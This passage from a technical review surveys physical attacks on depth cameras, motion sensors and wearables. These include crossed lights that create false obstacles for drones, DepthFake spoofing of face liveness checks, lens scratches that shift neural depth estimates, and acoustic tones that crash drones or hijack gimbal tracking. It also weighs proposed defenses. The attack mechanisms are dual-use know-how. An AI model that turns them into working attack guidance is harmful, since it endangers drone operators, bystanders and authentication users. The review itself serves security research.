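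Zhou and colleagues tested two commercial stereo cameras and a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 drone. They counted an attack on the drone as successful if the drone reported an obstacle less than 6 meters away, the range at which its obstacle avoidance reacts. By that criterion, the attack worked from up to 13 meters away at night and 8 meters by day. The paper's headline figure of 15 meters at night includes cases where the drone reported a false obstacle more than 10 meters away, which would not make it react. On one of the stereo cameras, the attack created false surfaces in daylight from up to 11 meters away.

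The attacker has only rough control over where the obstacle appears. With crossed beams at night, the drone's readings were close to what the formula predicts. With uncrossed beams and the lights 4 to 8 meters away, the formula predicts an obstacle at about 1 meter, but the drone reported one at 10.5 to 16 meters. The arrangement with the longest range has both lights covering both lenses, and it produced readings from 1.5 to 16 meters when the lights were 13 meters away.

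That was still enough to disturb a drone in flight. Lights 7 meters away made it stop and hover while the pilot was trying to fly it forward. They also pushed it off course in a mode where the drone follows a person and avoids obstacles on its own. The attack worked in rain, snow and wind, with the drone flying at 1 meter per second and 2 to 3 meters up. It could fail if the drone flew fast or high, or if the surrounding light exceeded 4,000 lux. Direct sunlight can be more than ten times as bright, so the daytime results apply to dull days. Zhou and colleagues steered a drone along a chosen path only in a simulator.

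Newer matching software does not solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues gave images from the real attack to three neural networks for stereo matching, all three still produced the false match from the crossed beams, and only one smoothed away the flare discs. One stereo camera also had an infrared projector as a second source of depth information, but the false obstacle remained with the projector on, probably because the bright lights washed out the infrared pattern. This was a weak test of sensor fusion, since both sources of depth depended on light entering the same device. Software could try to detect the attack by looking for saturated pixels, but the sun and headlights cause those too.

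### Structured-light cameras

Face authentication systems use depth to reject photographs. A typical system finds a face, checks that it belongs to a live person, and compares it with the stored face. The liveness check uses the depth image and often the color image, while the comparison usually uses only the color image. An attacker with a good photo of the enrolled user therefore mainly has to get past the liveness check.

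A structured-light camera stores the positions at which its projected dots would land on a flat surface at a reference distance z₀. If a dot appears shifted sideways by Δx, the camera calculates the distance z from

1/z = 1/z₀ − Δx ÷ (f·L),

where f is the camera's focal length and L is the spacing between camera and projector. The camera assumes that the shape of the surface caused the shift. Wu, Cheng and colleagues, in *DepthFake* (2023), cause it in the projector instead. They estimate the shape of the victim's face from a single photo with a neural network, calculate how far that face would have shifted each dot, and project the shifted dots onto a flat print of the photo. The camera recovers a face-shaped surface from a sheet of paper.

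Some systems also check the color image for signs that the face is printed. To pass this check, Wu and colleagues added small white squares to the photo, keeping each one that raised the system's confidence that the face was live. They tested three commercial systems with 50 faces, 40 from research databases and 10 from volunteers. The table shows the share of video frames that each system accepted as showing a live person.

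| System | Depth check only | Depth and color checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent Cloud | 73.3% | 55.5% |
| Baidu Cloud | 68.8% | 48.0% |
| 3DiVi | 96.0% | 68.5% |

The averages are 79.4 and 57.3 percent, although the abstract gives 59.4 percent for the second. In a separate test with the ten volunteers, every photo that passed the liveness check also passed the face comparison. Wu and colleagues then attacked a commercial access-control device of a type used in Chinese airports and banks. The device rejected a plain photo but accepted 61 percent of frames under attack, sometimes more than six in a row, so requiring several accepted frames might not have stopped the attack.

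The attack requires considerable preparation and access. The attacker must own a camera of the same model to copy its dot pattern, and must stand at the device with a print and an infrared projector. Success dropped to about 30 percent when the projector was more than 6 centimeters to one side of the camera. In the access-control test, Wu and colleagues also covered the device's own dot projector. To use the white squares, the attacker needs the confidence score from the color check, which a real device may not reveal. An attacker doesn't need this feedback if the system checks only depth.

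Wu and colleagues recommend changing the dot pattern at random, so that the attacker would have to read each new pattern and reshape it in time. Because the attack involves covering the device's projector, a device could also switch its projector off for a moment and reject the scan if dots were still visible.

### Time-of-flight cameras

A continuous-wave time-of-flight camera works out distance from the phase of its returning light. It takes at least three brightness measurements at different points in the cycle and fits a wave to them. Lee and Gupta, in *Stochastic Exposure Coding for Handling Multi-ToF-Camera Interference*, explain what happens when a second camera lights the same scene at the same frequency. The two returning waves add up to a single wave of that frequency, so the fit still works, but the phase is wrong. If the camera's own light has strength A and phase φ, and the other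 light has strength B and phase θ, the measured phase φ′ satisfies

tan φ′ = (A sin φ + B sin θ) ÷ (A cos φ + B cos θ).

At 20 megahertz, a full cycle corresponds to 7.5 meters, so a surface 2 meters away gives a phase of 96 degrees. If an equally strong second source arrives with a phase of zero, the measured phase is 48 degrees and the camera reports 1 meter. As the second source gets stronger, the measured phase φ′ approaches that source's phase θ. An attacker with a bright enough light could in principle choose the distance, but only by keeping the light synchronized with the camera's modulation. Otherwise θ drifts, and so does the false distance.

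A source at a clearly different frequency averages out over the exposure and does not shift the phase, but its light still adds noise. By Lee and Gupta's formula, a second source three times as strong as the camera's own returning light doubles the random error when there is no sunlight.

To avoid both effects, Lee and Gupta divide the exposure into short slots and switch the camera and its light on in each slot with probability p. The camera discards slots with unusually high light levels, since another camera was probably active. With one other camera using the same scheme, a slot is on and undisturbed with probability p(1 − p)², because each slot overlaps two of the other camera's slots. This probability is highest at p = 1/3, where about 15 percent of the slots are usable, and the camera makes up for the lost time with brighter pulses. The method assumes that the other source is also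 off most of the time. An attacker could leave a light on throughout, and the camera might then discard every slot and report no depth.

There is little evidence on deliberate attacks. In *ToF距離画像カメラの測定パルス光なりすましに対する計測セキュリティ評価システム*, Sakurazawa, Fujimoto and Matsumoto (2018) compared several time-of-flight cameras under simulated attacks with false light pulses, and found that the effect on the depth image depended on the kind of pulse the camera used. Their 2019 paper, *An Instrumentation Security Metric for ToF Depth-Image Cameras*, applies a rating from an international security standard to such attacks. The closest recent hardware result comes from Sato and colleagues' tests, in which the L515, a short-range LiDAR sold as a depth camera, lost most of its points. None of these studies shows that an attacker can draw a chosen shape in a continuous-wave camera's depth image.

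An attacker may not need to disturb the depth measurement to evade detection. A detector called Scoop is designed to detect photographs of screens by comparing the depth that a time-of-flight sensor measures with the depth that a neural network estimates from the picture. *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection* describes a way around it, using a mirror that reflects infrared light but lets visible light through. The camera photographs a deepfake on a monitor, while the mirror sends the sensor's infrared light to a cardboard cutout of the same person. The sensor measures the cutout correctly, but the comparison is valid only if the camera and the sensor capture the same object.

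### Depth estimated from a single image

Some systems have no depth sensor and estimate distance from a single ordinary image. Many scenes could produce the same image, so a neural network has to rely on learned cues such as outlines, shading and where an object meets the ground. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called SLASH, which disturbs those cues with small scratches on a camera's lens or transparent cover. When headlights or a glint of sunlight hit a scratch, it scatters the light into a bright streak across the image. Without a bright light, the image looks normal.

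The attacker can choose only the angle and position of each scratch. The streak is centered at the point on the scratch's line nearest to the light, and its length depends on the camera's optics because a scratch so close to the lens is far out of focus. With two scratches, the attacker has four numbers to optimize. The search used by He and colleagues tried 100 combinations, looking for the one that most reduced, or most increased, the network's average distance estimate for one vehicle over a sequence of 3 to 20 frames. The attacker needs one-time access to the camera, approximate knowledge of its optics, and a similar depth model to test on, but does not have to be present afterward.

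They first simulated the attack on 892 frames from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. The table shows the average change in estimated distance at night, as a percentage of the true distance.

| Depth network | Random scratches | Optimized to bring closer | Optimized to push farther |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MonoDepth2 | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

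Optimization clearly matters, but the two largest shifts come from different networks, and each network's estimates are much easier to shift in one direction than the other. The final error also depends on the network's error before the attack. Without scratches, md4all placed vehicles 13.9 percent too far away at night, so the attack that made them appear closer left them 18.5 percent too near. Three detectors that draw 3D boxes from single images were less affected, with average shifts of at most 8.5 percent.

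A real scratch has to work on vehicles the attacker has never recorded. On new scenes, with vehicles at similar distances and angles, the scratches kept 24 to 92 percent of their effect. Scratches optimized for one depth network also shifted the depth estimates of the others. The scratches barely changed the distances estimated by the 3D detectors, but made the detectors miss 13 to 52 percent of the vehicles detected without the attack.

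For the physical tests, He and colleagues mounted two cameras on a tripod, one with a scratched cover and one with a clean cover, and drove a car toward them. They had optimized the scratches on nuScenes and engraved them by hand. The effect was strongest when the car was between 15 and 30 meters away. By day, md4all estimated a car's distance as about 26 meters from the scratched camera's image and about 20 meters from the clean camera's. At night the typical shift was about 7 meters. With the car's lights off, the same cover changed the average estimate by no more than 1.6 percent, so the scratches had little effect without a trigger. The tests had no LiDAR to measure the true distance, so these shifts are differences between the two cameras' estimates. Estimates through two clean covers also differed by 3 to 6 percent at night, well below the largest shifts.

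Adding a second lens does not necessarily prevent depth errors. When He and colleagues put a scratched cover over one lens of a commercial stereo camera, the camera reported a continuous surface about 2 meters away, although the real surface was 21 meters away. The scratch caused a streak in only one of the two images, but that was enough to disrupt the matching between them.

At night, two programs that remove lens flare reduced the 23.0 percent shift on md4all only to 21.5 and 19.6 percent, though they removed more than half of the effect by day. He and colleagues also retrained md4all on images with simulated scratches, but when they optimized new scratches against the retrained network, the shifts were almost as large as before. Inspecting the lens would be a more direct defense, although a scratch looks like ordinary wear.

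None of these tests used a camera behind a windshield, where many cars have theirs, or a vehicle that braked or steered based on the depth estimate. The attack also fails when streaks from many other lights hide the intended one.

### Replacing the depth map with a generated one

Attackers can also use networks that estimate depth from images. *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* (Kawachi and Matsuura, 2026) studies systems that grant access only if a phone is at a registered place. The phone captures an image and a depth map, picks out distinctive points in the image, and calculates their 3D positions. A server compares these with the positions recorded when the place was registered. In principle, only someone standing there could supply depth that fits. An attacker elsewhere can generate a depth map from a public photo of the place and substitute it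 for the sensor's. This form of data injection requires control of software on the phone.

Kawachi and Matsuura trained a detector to recognize forged depth from its geometry. The most useful clue has nothing to do with the quality of the forgery. To turn an image point u with depth d into a 3D position X, the phone calculates

X = d·K⁻¹·(u, 1),

where K is a matrix that holds the camera's focal length and the center of its image. The server projects X back into the image with its own copy of K. If the attacker has guessed K slightly wrong, the point misses its original position by 24 to 28 pixels, compared with about 0.4 pixels for a genuine query.

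When the attacker guessed K, the detector reached an AUC of 0.997 to 0.999 on forgeries from three depth networks. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random forgery as more suspicious than a random genuine query, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An error of 2 percent in K was enough to expose the attacker. But an attacker can get K from an augmented-reality app, and with the correct K the AUC fell to between 0.54 and 0.61. An error in K is also detectable only because the phone calculates the 3D positions. If the server calculated them from the depth map instead, the attacker's K would not be used.

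The server can still check the shape of the scene by rotating and shifting the registered points to fit the new ones as closely as possible, then measuring the distances left over. Generated depth tends to distort local shapes, so it leaves larger distances. A detector retrained to use this clue reached 0.70 and 0.82 on forgeries from two of the networks, even when the attacker knew K and copied the phone's rounding of image positions. In another test, limited to views within 20 centimeters and 12 degrees of the registered one, retrained detectors reached 0.98 or more. They fell to chance only when every forged point had its true 3D position, which an attacker could not get from a photo. That test also used different training data, so its higher scores do not invalidate the lower ones.

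The study does not show how often a forger would get in. Most of its tests gave the attacker the exact image that a genuine user would have taken. When Kawachi and Matsuura attacked using photos taken from other viewpoints, the place-matching step rejected every attempt before the forgery detector was needed. The near-perfect detection may also be due partly to differences in how they recorded the genuine and forged data. In a stricter comparison on iPad recordings, with the clue from K removed, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.92.

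The attacker must overwrite the depth map after it leaves the sensor and before the phone calculates the 3D positions. Kawachi and Matsuura point out that this injection is impossible if hardware protects that whole path. A tamper-resistant sensor alone is not enough, because ordinary software can still replace its output. A protected path would not stop DepthFake, where the camera itself measures the false surface. It also would not be a complete defense on phones without a depth sensor, because their own software may estimate depth from images in normal use.

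## Sound attacks on accelerometers and gyroscopes

Sound can make a motion sensor report movement that never happened. In an accelerometer, it can move the tiny mass on springs just as a real jolt can. An attacker using this out-of-band attack has to know how the sensor responds to sound, but often needs to know little about the software that uses the readings.

A loud tone at the right pitch is enough to make an accelerometer's or gyroscope's readings useless. Making the sensor register a movement chosen by the attacker is much harder, especially if the device is moving.

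### Resonance

A mass m on springs of stiffness k has a natural frequency

f = (1/2π) · √(k/m).

If something pushes the mass at its natural frequency, each push adds to the motion, as when someone pushes a child on a swing. This effect, called resonance, allows the weak pressure of a sound wave to build up a large movement. At other frequencies, the pushes mostly cancel out.

Gyroscopes have the same weakness. The usual type keeps a small mass vibrating along one line. When the chip turns, the Coriolis effect deflects the mass sideways in proportion to the speed of rotation, and the chip measures the deflection. Sound can push the mass sideways without any rotation. *KITE* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that accelerometers usually resonate below 10 kilohertz, which people can hear, and gyroscopes between about 18 and 30 kilohertz, which most people can't.

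Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT* (2017), describe the effect on an accelerometer with a simple sum:

reported acceleration = s(t) + A₁A₀ cos(2πFt + φ).

Here s(t) is the true acceleration, and F, A₀ and φ are the frequency, strength and phase of the sound. The factor A₁ is the share of the sound's strength that affects the mass, and it peaks at resonance. To check the model, they put an accelerometer on a platform that vibrated 70 times a second and played a tone of nearly 3 kilohertz from 10 centimeters away. The output was the sum of the two vibrations.

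In a well-designed sensor, a low-pass filter, which blocks fast signals and lets slow ones through, should remove this tone before the chip converts the signal to numbers. Most of the accelerometers that Trippel and colleagues tested took fewer than 1,500 readings per second, so they could correctly measure only vibrations below 750 hertz. Most resonated above 2,500 hertz, well above that range. Two common design flaws let the tone affect the readings.

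### Aliasing and clipping

Aliasing occurs when the filter lets some of the tone through and the chip then samples it too slowly. Suppose the chip takes Fₛ readings per second, so that reading number k comes at time k/Fₛ. Any tone can be written as F = N·Fₛ + f, where N is a whole number and f is the remainder. The false part of reading k, with A as its strength, is then

A cos(2π(N·Fₛ + f)k/Fₛ + φ) = A cos(2πNk + 2πfk/Fₛ + φ) = A cos(2πfk/Fₛ + φ).

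The term 2πNk is a whole number of cycles, so it disappears, and the readings are identical to those from a slow vibration at frequency f. At 1,500 readings per second, a tone of 5,000 hertz looks like a vibration of 500 hertz. A tone of 4,500 hertz, exactly three times the sampling rate, looks like a constant acceleration of A cos φ, because every reading samples the wave at the same point in its cycle.

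Clipping happens earlier, in the amplifier. Resonance can swing the mass farther than any motion the designers planned for, and the amplifier then cuts off the peaks of the signal. If it cuts the top and bottom equally, the average stays at zero, but many amplifiers cut one side more than the other. In the extreme case, an amplifier cuts off everything above a level c and leaves the downward swings intact. For a wave of height A, larger than c, the average then drops by

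(1/π) · [√(A² − c²) − c · arccos(c/A)].

If A is twice c, the average drops by about 0.22c. The low-pass filter removes the rapid wave but passes the shifted average because it is constant. The chip therefore outputs a steady acceleration that doesn't exist, and even a perfect filter after the amplifier would not prevent this.

### Output biasing and output control

Trippel and colleagues built an attack on each flaw. One of them, output biasing, uses aliasing. The attacker tunes the tone to a multiple of the sampling rate so that the false reading stays constant, then varies the tone's strength or phase to shape the reading. The attacker can't observe the phase φ directly and needs feedback from the sensor to adjust it. The false reading also drifts whenever the sampling clock drifts. All the digital accelerometers in the study had slightly irregular clocks, which limited the attacker to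 one or two seconds of control. Analog accelerometers connected to a precise converter allowed tens of seconds.

In an output control attack, the attacker varies the sound's loudness to change how much of the wave the amplifier clips, or cuts off, which shifts the wave's average. The attack doesn't depend on the sampling clock and works for as long as the sound continues. Trippel and colleagues demonstrated both attacks by making accelerometers output a waveform that spelled "WALNUT".

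Researchers tested two samples each of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, with a speaker 10 centimeters away at about 110 decibels (a hair dryer produces about 90). They counted a model as vulnerable if the sound changed either the average reading or its fluctuation by at least 0.1 g. By that criterion, 15 models were vulnerable to output biasing and 13 to output control. The results table shows that 17 of the 20 were vulnerable to at least one of the two. Both samples of each model behaved the same way, so an attacker can buy and study another copy of the sensor instead of the target.

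The size of the effect ranged from 0.13 g to 7.9 g. Five of the models were automotive sensors from one manufacturer. Three of these showed no resonance, and the other two were off by at most 0.15 g. A sixth model, which carmakers use in alarms and hill-start systems, was off by up to 1.3 g.

There is less evidence about complete cars. *HEMA* (Yedla Ravi, Kabir and Ray, 2025) presents a small vehicle for teaching students about these attacks but reports no measurements. It cites a 2022 paper that describes an attack on the gyroscopes of car stability control and tests a proposed defense in simulation.

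### When disruption is enough

A flying drone depends on its gyroscope to stay level, so an attacker can bring it down by disrupting the gyroscope's readings without controlling them. Son, Shin and colleagues, in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), tested 15 gyroscope models with an ordinary speaker and found that seven resonated, making their readings fluctuate up to 31 times as much. The other eight may not be safe, because data sheets list resonant frequencies for five of them, some partly above the range tested.

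Son and colleagues then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and fixed a small speaker to each, 10 centimeters above the sensor. The first drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its flight software compared the measured rotation with the pilot's commands and adjusted the rotors to correct the difference, without checking whether the measurements were plausible. During the attacks, the rotor commands jumped between their minimum and maximum values.

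The second drone kept flying normally. Sound affected only the gyroscope axis that measures changes in heading, and the drone also had a magnetometer to measure heading.

These results provide little evidence about attacks from a distance. The first drone crashed at volumes down to about 30 percent of the speaker's maximum amplitude, or 108.5 decibels at the gyroscope. Sound in open air loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so Son and colleagues calculated a range of 17 centimeters for their speaker and 37 meters for a device that produces 140 decibels at 1 meter. Gao and colleagues later cited 37 meters as a distance that professional equipment could reach, but Son and colleagues had not tested an attack at that range.

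Disrupting a sensor's readings can also be enough to deceive a wearable device. Trippel and colleagues played a steady tone at a Fitbit One for about 40 minutes, and it counted 2,100 steps. The tone made the readings fluctuate, and the device counted the fluctuations as steps, so the team did not need to shape the signal. The false steps earned 21 rewards points, which the team did not redeem.

### Steering a device

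Trippel and colleagues also used output control to drive a toy car. A phone app steered the car according to the phone's tilt, as measured by the accelerometer. The phone's own speaker played a sound file that controlled the reported tilt, making the car go forward, stop and reverse. This attack requires no equipment near the victim, but the victim's phone has to play the file. It also involves only one axis on a phone that is lying or standing still.

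*KITE* extends control to devices that turn and move in several directions, such as drones. One of the three sources of error Gao and colleagues had to overcome was drift in the sampling clock. They recorded the sensors in seven people's phones for two weeks and found that a nominal rate of 50 readings per second varied within a range of 0.3. Aliasing multiplies this drift by the factor N, which is about 400 for a tone near 20 kilohertz sampled at that rate. A drift of 0.01 readings per second therefore makes a constant false reading oscillate four times a second. Gao and colleagues measure this oscillation with a camera or an attached sensor and adjust the tone to cancel it.

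Sound tends to affect several axes at once. In an accelerometer, it mainly affects the axis that points toward the speaker, and in a gyroscope, the axes at right angles to that direction. Gao and colleagues combined three speakers in different positions so that the unwanted effects canceled out. On a stationary drone, the false motion pointed within 9 degrees of the intended direction.

The attacker's hardest problem is that the target moves. At 20 kilohertz, sound in air has a wavelength of about 1.7 centimeters. If the target moves about 9 millimeters toward the speaker, the wave arrives half a cycle earlier, which reverses the sign of the false reading. Real rotation also mixes with the sound inside a gyroscope and adds noise.

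When the target was stationary, Gao and colleagues could control its readings precisely. From 2 meters away, they made a gyroscope register a rotation of 2 degrees per second, with a median reading of 2.013 and hardly more fluctuation than during real rotation. They manipulated a phone's gyroscope from 10.3 meters and its accelerometer from 7.6 meters. However, the false accelerations reached only 0.8 meters per second squared, which is less than 0.1 g and far below what Trippel and colleagues obtained at 10 centimeters.

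Remote control of moving targets worked only on simple machines. The team controlled the gyroscope of a slow self-balancing robot from up to 3 meters away, using a camera to track its distance. The tracking software took about two seconds to produce a result, so it could not follow a target that kept changing speed. Flying drones crashed when the team attacked them remotely. One drone's readings fluctuated almost the same way as with a plain, unshaped tone, so the more sophisticated method only disrupted the drone.

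To steer a drone in flight, Gao and colleagues had to attach a device to its shell. The device's vibrations reach the sensor through solid material, and its distance from the sensor stays the same as the drone moves. In one test, the device made a drone miss a planned turn and then turn the opposite way. In a second test, it made the drone stop. The team had disabled GPS, which would otherwise have given the drone an independent measurement of its position. The attack is strong, but the attacker must touch the drone beforehand.

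Gao and colleagues also produced false steps by making a phone's gyroscope repeat a pattern copied from a person's walk. A popular step-counting app recorded about 3,300 steps in an hour. Trippel and colleagues got only slightly fewer from the Fitbit with a plain tone, so a high step count does not show that an attacker can imitate a particular movement.

### Headsets

To keep virtual objects in place while the wearer moves, a mixed-reality headset constantly estimates its pose (its position and orientation) by combining camera images with readings from its inertial measurement unit (IMU). *Siren Song* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether false motion readings could disturb this estimate while the cameras worked normally.

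They first altered recorded IMU readings and fed them to two open-source programs, ORB-SLAM3 and OpenVINS. ORB-SLAM3 misplaced the device by about 1.1 meters when they added 2.1 meters per second squared to one axis. When they added more than about 6, it lost track and reset its position to the starting point. OpenVINS does not reset, and its position estimate drifted without limit, in some cases long after the false readings had stopped. These tests show how pose software reacts to false readings, but the team chose the size of the errors partly from earlier publications. On the headset they later attacked, sound mostly increased the fluctuation of the readings and shifted their average less.

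Huang and colleagues put the headset, a Microsoft HoloLens 2, on a remote-controlled car and played a single tone at 85 decibels from 5 to 10 centimeters away while the car drove forward. After the car and the tone stopped, the headset's estimated position jumped back to the starting point in more than 90 percent of trials. The attack failed below about half the speaker's maximum volume. It still worked when the same speaker also played rock music that largely masked the tone.

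The same tone had no effect on a stationary headset. Huang and colleagues suggest that the software can filter out the false readings as noise when the headset is still, but can't separate them from real motion when it is moving. A second headset, the Meta Quest 3, showed no clear resonance, possibly because of its casing or the position of its sensors.

After a reset, virtual objects moved with the headset instead of staying in place. In one demonstration, a virtual wall that the wearer should have been able to walk past stayed in front of the headset and blocked the view. In another, virtual objects carried over into a space meant to be private. The attacker can choose when to cause a reset and predict the disruption that follows, but can't control the position the headset calculates for itself.

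Huang and colleagues' third demonstration, which they call clickjacking, is less convincing. A virtual keyboard drifted up and down during the attack, which would make typing difficult, but they did not show that a wearer pressed a key the attacker had chosen. They also describe the wearer as stationary, although the tone had no effect on a stationary headset in their main test.

### A drone's stabilized camera

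Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorized mount that keeps it steady. When the gimbal's gyroscope reports a rotation, the motors turn the camera the other way. A false reading therefore moves a camera that was already steady. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used this to make a drone switch from following one person to following another.

Tracking software usually relies on its target moving only a little between video frames. Some programs predict the target's next position and match it with the nearest detected person. Others search for someone who looks similar, but only near the target's last position. If the camera swings sideways at the right moment, a bystander appears where the software searches for the target.

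An aliased tone normally swings the camera back and forth. Li and colleagues monitor the gimbal and shift the sound by half a cycle whenever the camera starts to turn the wrong way. This reverses the false rotation, so the camera keeps turning in one direction. In 100 bench trials, the camera turned consistently in the direction they chose.

The attack is black-box with respect to the tracking model, because the attacker runs a substitute tracker and never sees the drone's video. The attacker needs to know much more about the sensor, and must study an identical gimbal in advance. During the attack, the attacker must also know the gimbal's orientation and the positions of the drone and both people. The second person must stand close to the first, in the direction the gimbal is easiest to turn.

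In simulations with two gimbals and five trackers, the drone under attack switched to the wrong target in 75.0 percent of trials and either switched or lost its target in 93.6 percent. The second figure is harder to interpret, because strong wind alone made one tracker lose its target in 75 percent of trials. Wind almost never caused a lasting switch, so the switching rate is better evidence that the attack works.

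Li and colleagues then attacked a commercial drone. The table combines their results for each type of test.

| Test | Trials | Switched to the wrong person | Switched or lost the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On a bench, transducer attached to the gimbal | 50 | 78% | 98% |
| On a bench, speaker about 10 cm away | 50 | 84% | 96% |
| In flight, transducer attached to the gimbal | 10 | 60% | 80% |

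The paper's headline success rate of 95.5 percent averages all 110 trials, only ten of which were in flight. In those ten, the drone hovered about 5 meters up and used its own built-in tracking. Sound sent through the air worked only in bench tests, at about 110 decibels. No one in these experiments steered a flying drone's camera with a remote speaker, although Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need physical access to the drone. They suggest that long-range ultrasonic emitters and lasers might extend the range.

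Banshee is also the only one of these attacks known to have targeted a system with learned models. Two of the five trackers used a neural network to detect people and vehicles, and two others used one to compare their appearance. The attack moved the camera so that the tracker linked a correctly detected person to the wrong track, but it did not make a network mislabel an object. The drones in the earlier experiments used conventional control software, the toy car's app responded to tilt, and the two open-source pose programs rely on geometry and optimization. The manufacturers' software in the step counters, the HoloLens 2 and the commercial drone is closed, and none of the papers identifies a learned classifier in it. None of the experiments tested whether sound can reproduce a perturbation computed against an activity classifier.

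The more advanced trackers were no better at resisting the attack. Trackers that compared appearance switched targets more often than those that relied on motion alone, because they locked onto the second person instead of losing track. Raising the video rate from 30 to 60 frames per second reduced the attack's success rate, since the camera then moves less between frames.

### Defenses

Manufacturers could remove both design flaws from new sensors. A low-pass filter that completely blocks the resonant frequency prevents aliasing, and therefore output biasing, but it does not stop output control if the amplifier before it clips the signal. To prevent clipping, the sensor needs an amplifier with a wider range or another filter before the amplifier. Trippel and colleagues recommend fixing both the filter and the amplifier, although the changes add cost, take up space and sometimes increase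 power consumption. Stiffer springs would move the resonant frequency farther from the filter's cutoff frequency but make the sensor less sensitive.

For sensors already in use, Trippel and colleagues propose two software changes. One, randomized sampling, delays each reading by a random amount, up to one full cycle of the resonant frequency. The readings then fall at random points on the wave, where positive and negative values are equally likely, so averaging several readings removes most of the false signal. Real motion changes so slowly that the delay barely affects its measurement.

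A sensor with several resonances needs a delay that covers a whole number of cycles of each. The paper calculates the delay from the least common multiple of the frequencies, which makes it too short. For resonances at 3 and 4 kilohertz, this gives a maximum delay of one twelfth of a millisecond, which is only a quarter of a cycle at 3 kilohertz. A delay of one millisecond would cover three cycles at 3 kilohertz and four at 4 kilohertz.

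Out-of-phase sampling takes two readings half a resonant cycle apart and averages them. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, the false signal cancels and the true acceleration remains. The cancellation is exact only at the frequency the designer assumed. If the tone is 5 percent higher, about 8 percent of the false signal remains. At twice the assumed frequency, the two readings are a full cycle apart and nothing cancels, which could matter for a sensor with a second resonance there.

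In tests on two analog accelerometers, both methods greatly reduced a false signal from output biasing. Neither stops output control, because clipping has already shifted the average before the chip takes a reading. Both also require software control over the exact time of each reading, which many digital sensors do not allow. Gao and colleagues add that random delays reduce the accuracy of normal measurements. They suggest alternating between two slightly different intervals instead, but they support this with a calculation, not an experiment. An attacker who learned the regular pattern might also be able to adapt to it.

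Damping weakens the sound before it reaches the sensor, so it helps against both kinds of attack. Son and colleagues covered a gyroscope with paper, acrylic, aluminum or foam, and all four worked about equally well. The effect of the sound fell to 24, 16 and 60 percent of its original size on the three axes. But a louder speaker can make up for this, and foam can trap heat around the sensor. Damping may also do little against a vibrating device attached to the shell. In Gao and colleagues' tests, vibrations affected a phone through more than a meter of metal, glass or plastic, and through 32 centimeters of a wooden table.

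Extra motion sensors help against an attack only if it does not affect them too. The autopilot that Gao and colleagues attacked had two IMUs, and both were vulnerable. The same problem arises if a vehicle uses an IMU to check its LiDAR.

For gimbals, Li and colleagues suggest comparing the gyroscope's readings with the camera's images, because a false rotation does not match the movement of the image. The check needs no new hardware, but they have not tested it against their attack, and an attacker who can also manipulate the image might evade it. Once the software detects an attack, it can limit how fast the gimbal turns. This limit lowered the attack's success rate in their experiments, but it also makes normal tracking worse.

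## False movement and impersonation with wearable devices

If a person shakes a fitness tracker while sitting, the accelerometer measures the shaking correctly, but the classifier may label it "walking".

A wearer may cheat by faking movement to appear more active. An impostor may copy another person's walk to get past a system that identifies people by how they move. An outsider may submit a synthetic recording of movement that nobody performed. *LABBA* (2026), a proposal for behavior-based authentication, also treats imitation and AI-generated data as separate attacks, and adds the replay of captured recordings. Cheating and imitation involve movement that a working sensor measures, whereas a synthetic recording bypasses the sensor and is a form of data injection.

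### Wearers who cheat

Some insurers give discounts to customers whose devices show regular exercise, which gives customers a reason to fake it. Saeb, Körding and Mohr (2015), in *Making Activity Recognition Robust against Deceptive Behavior*, paid 14 people to deceive a phone app that distinguished sitting from walking. Each participant first sat and walked normally to train the app. They then tried to make it detect walking while they sat, and sitting while they walked. They earned $2 each time they fooled it in more than half of its once-a-second checks. The phone beeped whenever it recognized the true activity, so participants could adjust their movements. After each success, the researchers retrained the classifier on the fake movements and let the person try again.

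Four people never succeeded. Most of the others fooled the first version more than 95 percent of the time, usually by shaking the phone or walking very smoothly. Retraining stopped all of them within a few rounds.

Saeb and colleagues also tested whether one person's fake movements help detect another's. They trained a classifier on normal data from 13 people and tested it on the fake movements of the fourteenth. It recognized the true activity 47 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Adding the 13 people's fake movements to the training data raised this to 84 percent and did not noticeably reduce accuracy on normal activity. The abstract compares 84 percent with 38 percent, but the 38 percent comes from classifiers trained on only one person.

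Even the improved classifier labeled seated cheaters as walking about a quarter of the time. The participants had developed their tricks against earlier versions, and nobody tried to deceive the final one with the beeps as a guide, so a determined cheater might fool it more often.

A wearer can also give the tracker to a more active friend. *Anti-Cheating* (Alshurafa, Eastwood and colleagues, 2014) presents detectors for shaking the device and for a change of wearer, tested on a monitoring system from a heart-health study of 90 women. The shaking detector reached an AUC of 0.99, and the change-of-wearer detector reached 0.94. An activity classifier would correctly label the friend's data "walking", so to detect the swap, the system must learn the original wearer's movement patterns from earlier recordings. This would not work if the friend had worn the tracker from the start.

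Commercial services face the same problem. In the StepBet app, players bet money that they will reach a step goal. According to *Put your money where your feet are*, a study of its users, the app flags suspicious step counts and may ask the player for more data from the phone or tracker.

### Imitating another person's walk

Gait authentication systems usually take readings from a phone in a trouser pocket. A system's false acceptance rate is the share of other people's samples that it accepts as the owner's. Researchers normally measure this rate with people who walk naturally and do not try to copy the owner.

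Early experiments, reviewed in *Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)* (Kumar, Isik and Phoha, 2020), suggested that deliberately imitating someone's walk hardly helps an attacker. Gafurov and colleagues had people of similar build imitate one another, and the error rate did not change. Mjaaland and colleagues gave six imitators five sessions of about an hour each, with videos and scores. None could match the target, and some got worse with practice as their walk became stiff. A seventh imitator trained for six weeks, with inconclusive results. Muaaz and Mayrhofer recruited people trained in mime, who also failed.

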